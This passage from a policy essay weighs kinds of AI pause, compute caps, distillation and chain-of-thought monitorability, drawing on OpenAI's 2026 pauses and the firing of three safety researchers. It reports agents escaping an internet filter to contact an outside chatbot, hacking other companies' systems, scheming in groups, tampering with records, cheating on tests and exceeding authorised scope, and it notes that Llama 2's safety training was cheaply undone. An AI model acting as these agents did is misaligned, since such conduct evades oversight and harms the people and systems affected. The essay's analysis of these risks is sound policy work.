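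Better algorithms alone can't explain a four-month lag. In that time, even a ninefold yearly gain only doubles what a given amount of compute can do. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Better algorithms would take about two years to make up a tenfold difference in compute at a threefold yearly gain, and about one year even at a ninefold gain.

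Part of the explanation may be that the comparison covers all the firms' spending on compute, including serving customers, so their training runs may have differed by less. Other open-weight developers have bigger budgets than these two. Followers also know which approaches worked, avoid paying for the failed experiments, and can copy the leaders' models.

This copying is called distillation. A developer sends a stronger model a large number of prompts, collects the answers, and trains its own model to give similar ones. The developer needs an account with the leading firm, not the model's parameters. It pays only to collect and imitate good answers, because the leader has already paid for the long process of finding them. Distillation can bring a follower close to the leader, but it's less useful for overtaking it, because it depends on having a better model to copy.

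In July 2026, the technology industry argued publicly over how freely to allow open-weight models and distillation. Simon Willison (2026) describes an open letter that defended open-weight models as part of a long tradition of building on other people's technology. Anthropic, which hadn't signed the letter, replied that it had never asked for a ban on open weights but wanted a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation operations". It argued that authoritarian governments might otherwise build models stronger than America's.

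Developers can make distillation harder, but some ways of doing so also limit outside research. OpenAI hides its models' raw chains of thought partly so that competitors can't train on them, and this also prevents outside researchers from reading them.

According to Epoch AI, American firms have developed every frontier model since 2023, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. An agreement among American firms alone would therefore cover the whole frontier when signed, but might cover much less of it a year later. For this reason, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a treaty led by the United States and China in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They warn that the longer governments wait, the more likely hardware is to spread beyond their control.

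Trask argues in *Today's Frontier AI companies will never exceed the AI capability frontier again* that the leading firms have already lost their lead, because combinations of models now outperform any single frontier system, and that no one developer will have the most capable system again. This matters if outsiders can assemble something dangerous from parts that are each harmless enough to release. But the leading firms can also combine models, and they have more compute and stronger models, so Trask's argument gives little reason to expect them to fall behind.

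### Training without a giant data centre

A firm that could train a frontier model on computers spread across the internet wouldn't need a data center that satellites could photograph. The main technical obstacle is slow connections. In ordinary training, the chips have to combine their results after each step before starting the next. A model with 100 billion parameters stored at 16 bits each takes up 200 gigabytes, and sending it at one gigabit a second takes about 27 minutes. If each step takes ten seconds to compute, the chips will spend nearly all their time waiting for data.

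Newer methods, such as DiLoCo, let each site train its own copy of the model before the sites combine their results. With 500 steps between exchanges, the sites in this example would compute for 83 minutes and then wait for 27 minutes. The copies drift apart a little while they train separately, which can make the training less effective.

According to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, the researcher Ege Erdil thinks that training a frontier model on a network of ordinary computers is almost impossible, though linking several small data centres might work. Epoch AI, by contrast, considers internet training technically feasible at frontier scale and finds that such runs have been growing about 20-fold a year, four times as fast as the frontier. If both trends held, a project a thousand times smaller than the largest run would catch up in about five years,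 but Epoch AI doubts that they will. Organisers still have to obtain the chips, and Epoch AI thinks it unlikely that anyone will gather a frontier amount of compute this way before 2030.

Few places can supply several gigawatts of electricity, so large companies have their own reason to spread training across several sites. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* argues that they could build smaller data centres near power plants with a few hundred megawatts to spare, and train one model across all of them. This wouldn't add new firms to the frontier. Inspectors would have more sites to visit, but each would still have more power than the 100 megawatts or so that GPT-4 probably needed.

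### When more of the compute goes into use

A limit on training compute also fails to cover the capabilities a model gains after training by thinking for longer or working in large teams. In 2025, about half of OpenAI's compute went to running models for its users, leaving a smaller share for research and training than in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than the final runs that produced its models.

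Toby Ord argued in 2025 that a shift in compute from training models to running them could undermine regulation based on training compute. A training threshold would treat two equally large models the same, even if one developer let its model reason for a hundred times as long, which could make that system much more capable.

The shift could also slow the spread of dangerous abilities. If a model is most capable only when it runs on thousands of chips, a criminal who downloads it for free won't get the full benefit. He could still use it for short tasks, but for a July-style attack with hundreds of agents he would have to pay for all their computing, and cloud companies might notice. For this reason, Ord thought open-weight models might matter less. The effect would be smaller if developers instead used the extra computation during training and then taught a cheaper model to imitate the results.

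Some dangerous models take little compute to train. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can, took less than 10²³ operations to train, and a similar model might help someone design a pathogen. Sastry and colleagues accept that controls on compute can't reliably cover models this small, and that governments need other ways to deal with them.

### The danger of having only a few

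Having only a few frontier developers makes a safety agreement possible, but it could also help a few people take power. For now, workers can refuse to help. Google withdrew from Project Maven, a military AI contract, after its employees protested. Employees would lose most of that influence once AI could do their jobs. If only five organisations had such AI, nobody else would have an equivalent system to resist with.

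Sastry and colleagues take this risk seriously, partly because their own proposals could add to it. A government that decides who gets chips could favour its friends and weaken its opponents. Powerful firms could persuade regulators to write rules that keep out competitors. Even a rule that several parties must approve each large training run, which would stop any single firm from going ahead recklessly, could let each party block research for its own reasons.

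They recommend limiting controls to industrial-scale computing, which would exclude consumer devices and most research. They also recommend protecting privacy and regularly reviewing which hardware the rules cover. In early 2024, they estimated that a training run of 10²⁶ operations would cost at least $100 million, far more than any university laboratory could afford.

The objection is strongest against plans to create concentration, for example by moving all frontier development into one international project. Sastry and colleagues discuss such a project and admit that in the worst case an oppressive government could take it over. The objection is weaker against rules for firms that already dominate. Leaving those five developers alone would not make them less powerful, and the public would learn less about what they are doing. Outside auditors, open records and courts that can overturn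 a regulator's decision would limit private power without requiring more organisations to train dangerous models.

Wider access would also let more people do safety research. The experiments by Li and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues, for example, required access to the models' parameters, which outsiders don't have for Astra.

The same access helps people who want to remove a model's protections. Researchers undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2 Chat with one graphics processor and $200, and the altered model then answered most harmful requests. Meta could do nothing about copies already downloaded. For a model with the hacking ability of July's agents, that would be a serious risk to accept in exchange for better research.

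Much safety research can probably use models a few months behind the frontier, which are already public. For questions about the newest models, developers can let outsiders work on their premises, as OpenAI did after the July attack. Google, Microsoft and xAI have agreed to let US officials test new models before release (Washington Examiner, *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government*, 2026). Independent researchers don't routinely have such an arrangement, but with so few developers, a handful of contracts would give them one.

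## What different kinds of pause do to each opportunity

People who argue about pausing AI often have different pauses in mind. What stops, and for whom, decides which safety levers a pause protects. Four versions cover most of the proposals:

- In a one-firm stop, a single leading developer halts training of its strongest models while its competitors carry on.
- Under a compute cap, the leading firms train no model with more than an agreed amount of compute, but research on new methods continues.
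- Under a full halt, governments around the world stop both large training runs and the research that makes AI more capable.
- Under a capability ceiling, nobody trains a model above an agreed level of ability, and alignment researchers keep working with the models that exist.

The table gives the likely effect of each kind of pause if it lasted two or three years. The entries are judgements, since nobody has tried any of these pauses for that long.

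| Pause | Readable reasoning | Work that people can check | Few frontier developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-firm stop | Weakened by new methods and other firms' choices | Weakened by rising capability at other firms | Weakened by spreading hardware and know-how |
| Compute cap | Weakened, possibly lost, through new methods | Weakened more slowly, as better methods raise capability | Weakened, or lost if the cap is low, as others reach it |
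| Full halt | Kept while enforcement holds | Kept, apart from gains from better use of old models | Mostly kept, but weakened by hidden hardware |
| Capability ceiling | Weakened by developers' cost-cutting, unless the rules forbid it | Kept if the ceiling is near today's level | Weakened by spreading hardware and know-how |

### One firm stops

*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) ranks five plans by how much political support they need. Plan A needs strong international cooperation and allows about ten years for safety work and a slow, controlled advance. In Plan B, the US government secures one to three years. In Plan C, the leading company uses its lead of two to nine months for safety work. Plan D has little institutional support, so a small team inside the company does what it can with limited compute. Plan E assumes even less support.

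A pause by a single company is Plan C. Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen later wrote rough notes on how a responsible company should carry it out, which *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* condenses. They advise the company to pause only once its AI could take over both AI research and safety work, because the AI would help most then. For example, if AI made safety research three times as fast, a six-month pause would yield 18 months of work at the old speed. If the company waited until AI made safety research ten times as fast, the same pause would yield five years of work.

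That is the best case for a single company stopping, and it depends on AI reasoning staying readable and AI work staying checkable, which may not last while the company waits. The notes treat some extra danger along the way as acceptable in exchange for more time at the end. They also say that AI takeover is arguably the most likely outcome of Plan C, because a few months are not enough to be confident of much.

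Greenblatt and Larsen also consider a company that stops for good and lets its competitors overtake it. The company could devote all its resources to safety research, offer the results to whoever leads next, and show governments that it meant its warnings. They think chief executives would probably refuse to do this, and that competitors might not use the results.

A firm that pauses can still read its own models' reasoning and check their work, but it can't stop a competitor from adopting a less readable design or training a model that experts can't judge. It also doesn't slow the spread of chips and know-how, and it gives the companies behind it time to catch up. Scher and colleagues estimate that even if all American developers stopped, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

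### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI has since stopped parts of its own work twice. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company had paused training on the models involved and that the world might have to pace AI development. *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios*, a forum dialogue from August 2026, quotes him as calling the attack the first security incident he had felt "very viscerally".

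On 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in the RL training meant to prepare its latest models for release. According to its September post *Path to Astra*, its largest planned RL run stayed on hold until 28 August. Work on Astra continued where it met stricter internal controls. OpenAI began releasing the model on 3 September, six days after the large run restarted.

The publicly known work from those weeks mostly concerned security and the attack itself. OpenAI tightened its controls and published a technical report on the incident, and METR published the outside inquiry on 26 August. This work was useful, but it didn't make models' reasoning more readable, and Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor.

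The September pause was broader. According to the Press Trust of India, an agent in a training run got past an internet filter on 20 September and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused other training, evaluation and tool-using inference for its most capable models. The Associated Press instead connected the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Reuters.

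OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. By early October, there was no public report that it had resumed.

Pausing evaluation as well matters for alignment research, because much of it consists of running capable models and watching what they do. Stopping that work can be the right response to agents that keep escaping, but researchers then lose some of the time the pause was supposed to give them. In the model of closing levers set out earlier, a team does better if it works through a pause, which it can't do if the pause stops its experiments too.

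Both episodes show that a leading firm can stop a large project at short notice, at least for a while. They are weaker evidence of whether it would accept a long delay while others overtook it. The White House accord, which OpenAI and its main American competitors signed days after the second pause, didn't require any of them to stop as well.

### A compute cap with research still going

A cap on training compute is easier to verify than most other limits, and it interferes little with universities and small firms. A variant that a commenter on AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026) calls "Plan A*" would go further by restricting the chip supply while letting algorithm research continue. The commenter thinks this alone would gain 15 to 30 years in many scenarios.

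The best argument for such a cap is that most research on algorithms also needs compute. Another commenter estimates, without giving a source, that about 90 percent of algorithmic progress depends on scale. If that is roughly right, scarce compute would slow the discovery of better methods as well as their use, and experts could keep checking AI's work for much longer. But the efficiency estimates given earlier suggest that progress could still be fast if the cap limited only the size of training runs.

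A cap also stops the leading firms from outspending everyone else. At the prices used earlier, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $520 million, which few firms can afford, while a run of 10²⁴ FLOP costs about $5 million. If the cap were 10²⁴ FLOP, hundreds of organisations could train models as large as anyone's, and the ones with the best methods would lead. An agreement among five firms would therefore soon exclude most frontier developers.

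A cap might push researchers towards less readable designs, though this is harder to judge. antra, a contributor at Anima Labs who argues against a pause in *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios*, thinks it would. antra argues that investors neglect new architectures because they expect the big developers to reach the same capabilities first by scaling, and that a credible pause would change that expectation. A commenter adds that people could hide architecture research because it needs billions of dollars and many megawatts but not a multi-gigawatt data centre. The commenter also expects that talented researchers who now see no hope of catching up would join in.

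Efficiency research can attract more money when scaling stops, even if it becomes no more profitable. Another participant asks why it would become more profitable, when firms already pay for it wherever it's worthwhile. But a firm with a billion dollars to spend on a better model picks the best option it has. If a bigger training run is against the rules, the money goes to the next best option, which is probably better methods.

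But better methods don't have to make reasoning less readable. A cap on training doesn't limit how long a finished model may reason, so developers could make up for smaller models by letting them write out more reasoning. In OpenAI's experiments, a smaller model that reasoned for longer was easier to monitor than an equally capable larger one. The cap also gives developers no particular reason to use looping, because looping saves memory rather than arithmetic.

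A shortage of chips has the opposite effect. It makes every token of written reasoning more expensive, so designs that write less become more attractive. Plan A* could therefore be worse for readable reasoning than a limit on training runs that leaves plenty of chips for running the trained models. People who propose compute caps seldom distinguish between limiting chips and limiting training runs.

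Even without a cap, developers had reasons to want models that write out less of their reasoning, since latent reasoning and looping both appeared while training runs were growing as fast as ever. A badly designed cap could speed up the shift to such models, but developers would still have those reasons after it was lifted.

### A full halt

Scher and colleagues propose an agreement to close these gaps by restricting research as well as compute. The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. Some models that anyone can already download exceeded the 10²⁴ limit. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴.

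Outside monitored facilities, nobody could gather more computing power than 16 H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. At the chip speeds assumed earlier, 16 H100s would take about six and a half years to do 10²⁴ operations. The limit would become less effective as methods improved. If the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold a year, after three years the same chips could train an equally capable model in about three months.

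This steady progress is one reason Scher and colleagues want to restrict research. If it continued, inspectors would have to watch ever smaller clusters and eventually home computers. That may be impossible, and Scher and colleagues think it would be wrong. Progress also comes in jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the necessary compute by a factor of 7.2, about two years' worth of normal progress, and another discovery like that might come with little warning. An approach other than deep learning might also need far less compute than any threshold is designed to catch.

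The research ban would cover work that advances general AI or makes the agreement harder to verify, with exceptions for narrow applications such as self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the restricted work. Governments would rely on intelligence, whistleblowers and interviews with these people. Inspectors would also check that permitted training runs used only approved methods, because an unfamiliar algorithm would be evidence of forbidden research.

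Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under their proposal, people would forgo benefits from more capable AI, the United States would give up its lead, industry and financial markets would lose money, and inspections could leak secrets. They also say that governments could misuse the power to track researchers and monitor computing, but think a private company with a superintelligence would be a greater danger to freedom. They call restricting research "normally a bad idea" and say that leaders are not yet worried enough to agree to any of these measures.

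A full halt would do the most for the three levers. Developers couldn't adopt a less readable design if the rules forbade both the research and its use in training. Models would stay within human reach, though people would find better ways to use the existing ones, which would remain legal to run. The coalition would keep track of the chips. The rules would need to cover the whole world, because Scher and colleagues expect a deal limited to the United States and China to hold for a couple of years before somebody else caught up.

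But a halt at today's level would also keep AI from becoming the research assistant that Leike wants to build. Current agents do badly at open-ended alignment research, and under a halt they would probably improve only slowly. Scher and colleagues accept this because they consider automated alignment research an irresponsible gamble. They argue that early human-level AI may be unable to solve alignment quickly, and that more capable AI would be more dangerous to build. They want a halt that can last for decades, with people doing much of the research.

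Nate Soares also prefers to shut development down. Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026), quotes his view that people who use AI to work on alignment will probably converge on wrong answers. Soares expects that they would push ahead even if the honest conclusion were that nobody can safely build superintelligence with anything like modern methods.

### A capability ceiling

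*AI 2040* is the most detailed plan for continuing under a ceiling. This scenario by six authors, including Greenblatt, describes what they think governments should do, not what they expect to happen. Axios' *First look* (2026) summarises it as a call for a "verified slowdown" agreed between the United States and China. In the scenario, the deal lets governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Even with this delay, the economy roughly doubles every year and only 8 percent of Americans are in paid work by the mid-2030s, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

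Under the deal described in Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the two governments would take joint control of new chips and track down an estimated 98.5 percent of existing ones. They would move these to licensed data centres that each side can audit. Existing companies would keep training models there, below a capability ceiling that rises at the same pace in both countries. Improvements would come mainly from more compute, because growth in compute is easier to see and control. In the mid-2030s, the ceiling would stop rising at about the level of the best human experts, and very large numbers of these AI systems would spend years working on alignment and other problems.

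The authors doubt the deal would last, so they don't plan a longer delay. Alexander points out that the START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for decades but have now lapsed, and that the nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years. A government that secretly kept 1.5 percent of its chips might reach a dangerous level of AI in somewhat more than a decade. Ordinary technical progress would eventually let a university laboratory train a dangerous model. Alexander adds that nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other disasters could still happen while people work on AI. For the same reasons, the authors rank a complete shutdown, which they call Plan S, below Plan A, although they consider it a serious proposal.

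A ceiling held at today's level would keep AI's work at a level human experts can follow and give them time to get better at checking it. *AI 2040* lets the ceiling rise much higher, to systems that match the best people in every field and produce far more than people could read. The plan's safety therefore depends mainly on keeping the systems inside guarded data centres and having AI from other companies and countries watch them. These measures could prevent an escape, but they do less to protect against flawed research that looks right, which Bowkis and colleagues expect even from AI with no hidden aims.

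A ceiling on capability might not keep reasoning readable without a ban on unreadable designs. Alexander expects firms that no longer race to have no reason to adopt such designs, but they could still compete on price. Two firms whose models had both reached the ceiling would win customers by being cheaper and faster, and a model that writes a tenth as much is both. In the scenario, governments can see all the research and ban designs they think unsafe, and a ban on unreadable designs would keep reasoning readable. Someone also has to measure capability well enough to enforce the ceiling, which is part of the appeal of limits based on perplexity.

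A ceiling also lets more developers catch up, and *AI 2040* speeds this up by requiring companies to publish their algorithms. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, told Axios that companies should be transparent about "everything but the model weights". Outsiders could then check the firms' safety claims, and the firms would gain less from racing to find new algorithms. But the plan would have to rely on controlling chips rather than on keeping the knowledge within a few firms.

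One critic of the scenario objects that somebody might publish an algorithm so efficient that controlling chips would no longer matter, and wants governments to restrict who can share AI research. A co-author replied that such restrictions would make it harder for the public to judge risks and safety claims. Another commenter argued that if the American and Chinese governments both had a very efficient algorithm and kept it from everyone else, each could run superintelligence without the other knowing.

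Defenders of the plan think covert projects would struggle. According to a reply in the LessWrong discussion of *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a secret project would have about one-thirtieth of the compute that the leading laboratories had before the deal, and would find it hard to use legal AI systems for research unnoticed. These obstacles would hinder a competitor that needs scale, but they wouldn't stop the kind of discovery that Byrnes expects, which might need only a graphics card.

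### Hardware stored up during a pause

If factories keep making chips during a training pause, developers can suddenly increase their training compute when the pause ends. People call the unused capacity a hardware overhang. Frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year, so after a two-year cap, developers could have enough chips to train models with 25 times as much compute as the cap allowed, provided they kept buying chips as before. They would probably buy fewer if they couldn't use them for training, but they would still want chips for serving customers.

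A treaty could avoid much of the jump by raising the cap in steps. If governments raised it fivefold each year after a two-year stop, developers would return to the old pace without making up for lost time. The danger is greatest when a pause collapses and all limits end at once.

Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* applies this objection to *AI 2040*. Under that plan, the world's compute grows about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that every tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, about five times as fast. If the deal failed in 2033, an explosion that would have taken a year could take two weeks, and if it failed in 2040, less than a day. Companies would also keep publishing algorithms that governments then forbade them to use, and a country that broke the deal could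 start using all of them immediately.

A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the essay replied that some steps take time however much compute there is. An experiment that needs a week to give a result still needs a week. Suppose a fraction *s* of a year's work can't go any faster, and the rest goes *k* times as fast. The whole process then takes

*T* = *s* + (1 − *s*)/*k* years

If *s* is 10 percent, a collapse in 2033, when *k* is 25, gives about 50 days, and one in 2040, when *k* is about 600, gives about 37. The extra hundredfold growth in compute then makes little difference. Nobody knows *s*, and AI might find ways around slow experiments, but Forethought's most extreme figures require *s* to be almost zero. Even 50 days would leave people very little time to check anything, so a weaker form of the objection still holds.

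*AI 2040* relies on a threat to keep the deal together. Nearly all American AI data centres would be in Mongolia, within China's reach, and their chips would need regular messages from China to keep running. China's data centres would be in Canada under the same arrangement. If either country broke the deal, the other would shut down and destroy its data centres. Forethought doubts that this would work. A government might detect a violation too late. Even if it detected one in time, responding would start a process that could destroy most of both countries' industry, so it might well prefer to join the race.

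The essay leans towards freezing the amount of hardware and letting AI improve slowly through better software. There would then be no stockpile of chips to make a collapse of the freeze worse. Governments could also allow more chips later, whereas cutting back after allowing growth would mean destroying valuable data centres. Forethought admits a large drawback. Developers with plenty of compute can run huge models that write out their reasoning, but software-led progress favours smaller models that reason in numbers rather than words.

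The pause that best prevents a hardware jump may be the worst for readable reasoning. This also weakens the argument about changing course later, because governments can bring chips back into use but nobody can undo the discovery of a cheaper, unreadable design. Scher and colleagues propose stopping research and large training runs together, which avoids this conflict, but they admit that existing chips would let a country that broke the agreement move quickly. They think rebuilding might take a decade or more if governments dismantled those chips and the factories that make them.

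We can learn almost nothing from OpenAI's pauses about how a pause affects these opportunities. OpenAI's compute had grown about 17-fold in two years, and at that rate it would grow only about 6 percent in two weeks.

### The case against pausing

Nora Belrose made several of these objections in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* in 2023. She argued that alignment research makes progress by testing ideas on capable models, and that without new models it would enter a "winter" in which plausible but false theories became accepted. She also expected a pause to move work to countries that hadn't joined it, and progress to jump when the pause ended. Her critics answered that they wanted a temporary measure that led to lasting international rules, and that few people wanted a short stop followed by the removal of every limit.

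Belrose also opposed a worldwide pause, even one that worked, because she thought enforcing it would require a government that might become a permanent tyranny. In the debate that followed, she put that risk at 30 to 40 percent if such a pause succeeded, and the risk of an existential catastrophe from a technical failure of alignment at 1 to 2 percent. By those estimates, a global pause would create far more risk than it removed. Someone who puts the risk from alignment failure at 30 percent, or thinks inspectors could enforce a treaty without a world government, would reach a different conclusion by the same reasoning.

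The lessons of the Hugging Face attack support her claim about capable models. A commenter on *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* asks whether years of experiments with GPT-4o alone would have produced methods that prevented the attack. If not, the commenter sees little hope of aligning superintelligence on the first attempt, with or without a pause.

But the same evidence weakens her case against pausing now. A pause in 2023 would have left researchers with models that couldn't carry out long tasks, whereas a pause in late 2026 would leave them with agents that scheme in groups, tamper with records and run useful alignment experiments. Researchers still have much to learn from these agents. Much of the recent work on monitoring has also used small models, which shows that researchers can study some questions without frontier models.

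Belrose was also more optimistic about alignment than later events justify. She cited training on human ratings as evidence of great progress, saying it had made unruly language models helpful and harmless. That training did make models much easier to work with, but it didn't stop later ones from cheating on tests or breaking into other companies' systems. Her predictions about displaced research and a jump after a pause remain untested, because no pause has been long or broad enough.

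antra's objection in the dialogue is mainly about incentives. A country that secretly builds a nuclear weapon gains little until others know about it, but secret AI is useful from the first day. antra therefore expects cheating within three or four years at most, by projects with worse oversight than today's laboratories. Frightened politicians could write bad rules and never lift them, and AI systems might come to treat people as opponents. Defenders of a pause answered that nobody can hide a multi-gigawatt data centre, and that a world serious enough to agree to a pause would also be better at enforcing it.

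Some of that disagreement is about values. antra would accept some futures in which people no longer hold power, as long as life and many kinds of minds flourished, whereas most safety plans exist to prevent such futures. The person who favoured a pause at the start of the conversation was less keen on a quick one by the end, but still wanted governments to draft the rules in case they needed them.

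People who don't expect superintelligence soon have a simpler reason to oppose a pause, since they would have to accept its downsides to prevent something they don't think is going to happen. Mowshowitz, who thinks superintelligence is probably coming soon, agrees that for this reason they should reject Plan A. They may still find the falling readability of models' reasoning worth fixing, but a developer can fix much of it without a pause.

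## Keeping these opportunities open, or replacing them

A developer can slow the loss of readable reasoning by not grading chains of thought, using fewer loops, or serving a smaller model that reasons for longer. The last two raise costs or reduce performance. Monitoring is also expensive. OpenAI has put the compute cost of monitoring its own systems at 20 percent, according to TNW. The developer bears the expense and any loss of performance, while most of the benefit goes to other people.

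### A private gain and a shared loss

Suppose five firms compete at the frontier. A firm that switches to a less readable design gains 3 points because its models are cheaper to run. Each switch also makes a serious accident more likely, which costs each of the five firms 1 point in lost customers, lawsuits and hasty new laws. A firm that switches is therefore 2 points better off, whatever the others do. But if all five switch, each gains 3 points and loses 5, so every firm ends up worse off than if none had switched, even before counting harm to the public.

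Suppose there are *n* firms, and each firm that switches gains *g* but causes a loss of *c* to every firm, itself included. A firm wants to switch if *g* > *c*, but if they all switch, they are all worse off when *g* < *nc*. So five firms are in this trap whenever the gain is between one and five times the loss.

The firms' situation may be less bad than that. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an opinion column in The New Indian Express, describes a preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute that models an AI race between two players. In one of the model's four outcomes, called Trust, both players would rather pause, but each fears that the other would take advantage. Firms deciding whether to keep reasoning readable could be in a similar position. Suppose the new design is worth only half a point while no other firm has it, but 3 points once a competitor does, because customers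 then expect lower prices. No firm wants to switch first, since it would lose half a point, but every firm wants to switch once another has. A false rumour that one firm has switched could then lead the others to switch, which Pachocki said he feared after the first reports about Astra.

The remedy depends on which of these situations the firms are in. If they only need reassurance, publishing what each is doing may be enough. If a firm gains by switching whatever the others do, there has to be a penalty for switching. In the first example, the penalty has to exceed 2 points if inspectors always catch a firm that switches, and 4 points if they catch it half the time.

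A good reputation among recruits can also change a firm's incentives. In the second part of his essay on pacing AI, Dario Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), likes this but worries that candidates may cite whatever they think will get them hired, and so mislead other firms about what matters to recruits. A firm might keep its models readable out of self-interest if doing so attracted enough good researchers, but nobody has shown that it does.

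### Company rules and industry norms

A company's own rule is the least binding remedy. *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (OpenAI, 2025) recommended against putting strong training pressure on a frontier model's chain of thought. Because the raw text might then be unfit for customers to see, OpenAI suggested having a separate model summarise or clean it up. A developer that does this has much less commercial reason to grade the reasoning itself. OpenAI meant the advice to be temporary, and hoped that research would find a way to train chains of thought without teaching models to hide their intentions.

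This rule takes little effort to follow, and OpenAI kept it after discovering its own accidental breach. But outsiders learn about a breach only if the company discovers it and chooses to tell them. The rule also has no effect on architecture or pretraining.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading AI developers, went further in January 2026. The Forum's issue brief *Chain of Thought Monitorability* recommends four norms:

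- Developers should create standard tests of monitorability and report the results with their models.
- They should avoid training chains of thought to "look nice".
- They should prefer architectures that need a chain of thought for long reasoning, until interpretability offers a similar level of insight.
- They should use monitorability scores when choosing algorithms, data and architectures.

Under the last norm, for example, a developer might reject a new algorithm that makes a model slightly more capable but makes its reasoning much harder to read.

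Each norm leaves developers a lot of discretion. They should report results "as appropriate", and the second and third norms apply only "all else equal". The brief adds that other considerations may override several of its recommendations. For example, grading a model's reasoning step by step might make AI safer even though it reduces monitorability. That is a fair point, but all else is hardly ever equal for a firm deciding whether to adopt a cheaper architecture, because the firm stands to gain from adopting it.

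Astra came out about seven months later. As the Forum had asked, OpenAI tested for the fall in monitorability and published the results in detail, which did some damage to its reputation. If the reports about looping are right, the preference for architectures that need written reasoning had less effect. Norms like these seem more effective at getting firms to disclose a loss of monitorability than at preventing it.

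The Forum also declined to recommend that developers publish their models' internal chains of thought, because public attention might tempt developers to tidy up the text. This reasoning is sensible, but without the chains of thought, outsiders can't check the scores.

### Reports that developers have to file

Some of this reporting is now required of firms that have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. According to TNW, a signatory has to send a Model Report to the EU's AI Office by the time a model goes on the market. The report covers the developer's tests and safeguards and any reports from outside evaluators. It also has to include five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from every relevant test, so that someone outside the company can judge the work. OpenAI has signed the full code.

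TNW presents this as the European counterpart of what Korbak and colleagues asked developers to publish, but with a deadline and a named recipient. The two match only loosely, because TNW's list doesn't include a monitorability score, and a sample of inputs and outputs may show very little about how a model reached its answer. A report to a regulator also does less than a published score to reassure competitors.

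American state laws have a different gap. *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) notes that they require developers to report safety incidents but don't specify what investigation should follow or what evidence developers must keep. A law could require developers to store records like the transcripts used in the Hugging Face inquiry for a few years, which would cost little compared with most safety measures. Such a law wouldn't help with reasoning that a model never wrote down.

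### The researchers' letter

Three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, lost their jobs at OpenAI around the start of October. Korbak and Balesni had led the 2025 position paper on monitorability. Balesni said all three had been pressing OpenAI to support an industry-wide commitment to keep AI reasoning monitorable, which meant talking to outside groups every day.

Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* reports the different accounts Korbak, Balesni and Wang gave of what OpenAI had told them. Korbak said the only reason he heard was the way he had communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni said OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked company secrets, which he denied. Wang said OpenAI's reason was that she had opened an executive's email. She said the company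 had given her access for recruiting and had not removed it when she asked, and that she reported the mistake to the company within minutes.

On 8 October, the fired OpenAI safety researchers published a letter to the company's board members and safety committees. It asked OpenAI to keep its promise to bring in outside auditors, keep frontier models monitorable, and let its researchers continue talking openly with other safety organisations. According to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, they also denied being the source for The Information's article about Astra's architecture and said that board members and senior executives had known about their outside contacts.

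OpenAI replied the next day in a statement reprinted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*. The company said an investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the letter described, but didn't say what the breach was. It also said the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns, and agreed with the letter that preserving monitorability "requires an industry-wide commitment, including from OpenAI". A research leader had already told staff that the company "strongly agreed" with the three recommendations. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* (2026) points out that OpenAI would have said this whether or not it meant it.

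Outsiders can't tell who is right about the dismissals. OpenAI may have legal reasons to keep evidence of a serious breach private, but it would have the same reasons to stay vague if it had no evidence. Either way, staff are now less sure what they may say to outside groups, and it's hard to negotiate a standard with other companies without talking to outsiders.

The letter's main demand was stricter than anything in the Forum's brief. It said that as long as developers rely on monitorability for safety, they should not make changes that reduce it further, with no exception for other considerations. Taken literally, this would stop more than looping, because better pretraining also lets models do more without writing out their reasoning. A developer that followed the rule would have to find a way to offset that loss before training a stronger model, or stop. This amounts to a conditional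 pause on much of frontier AI development, which may be why OpenAI found it easier to agree with the principle than to say what it would give up.

### What a law could require

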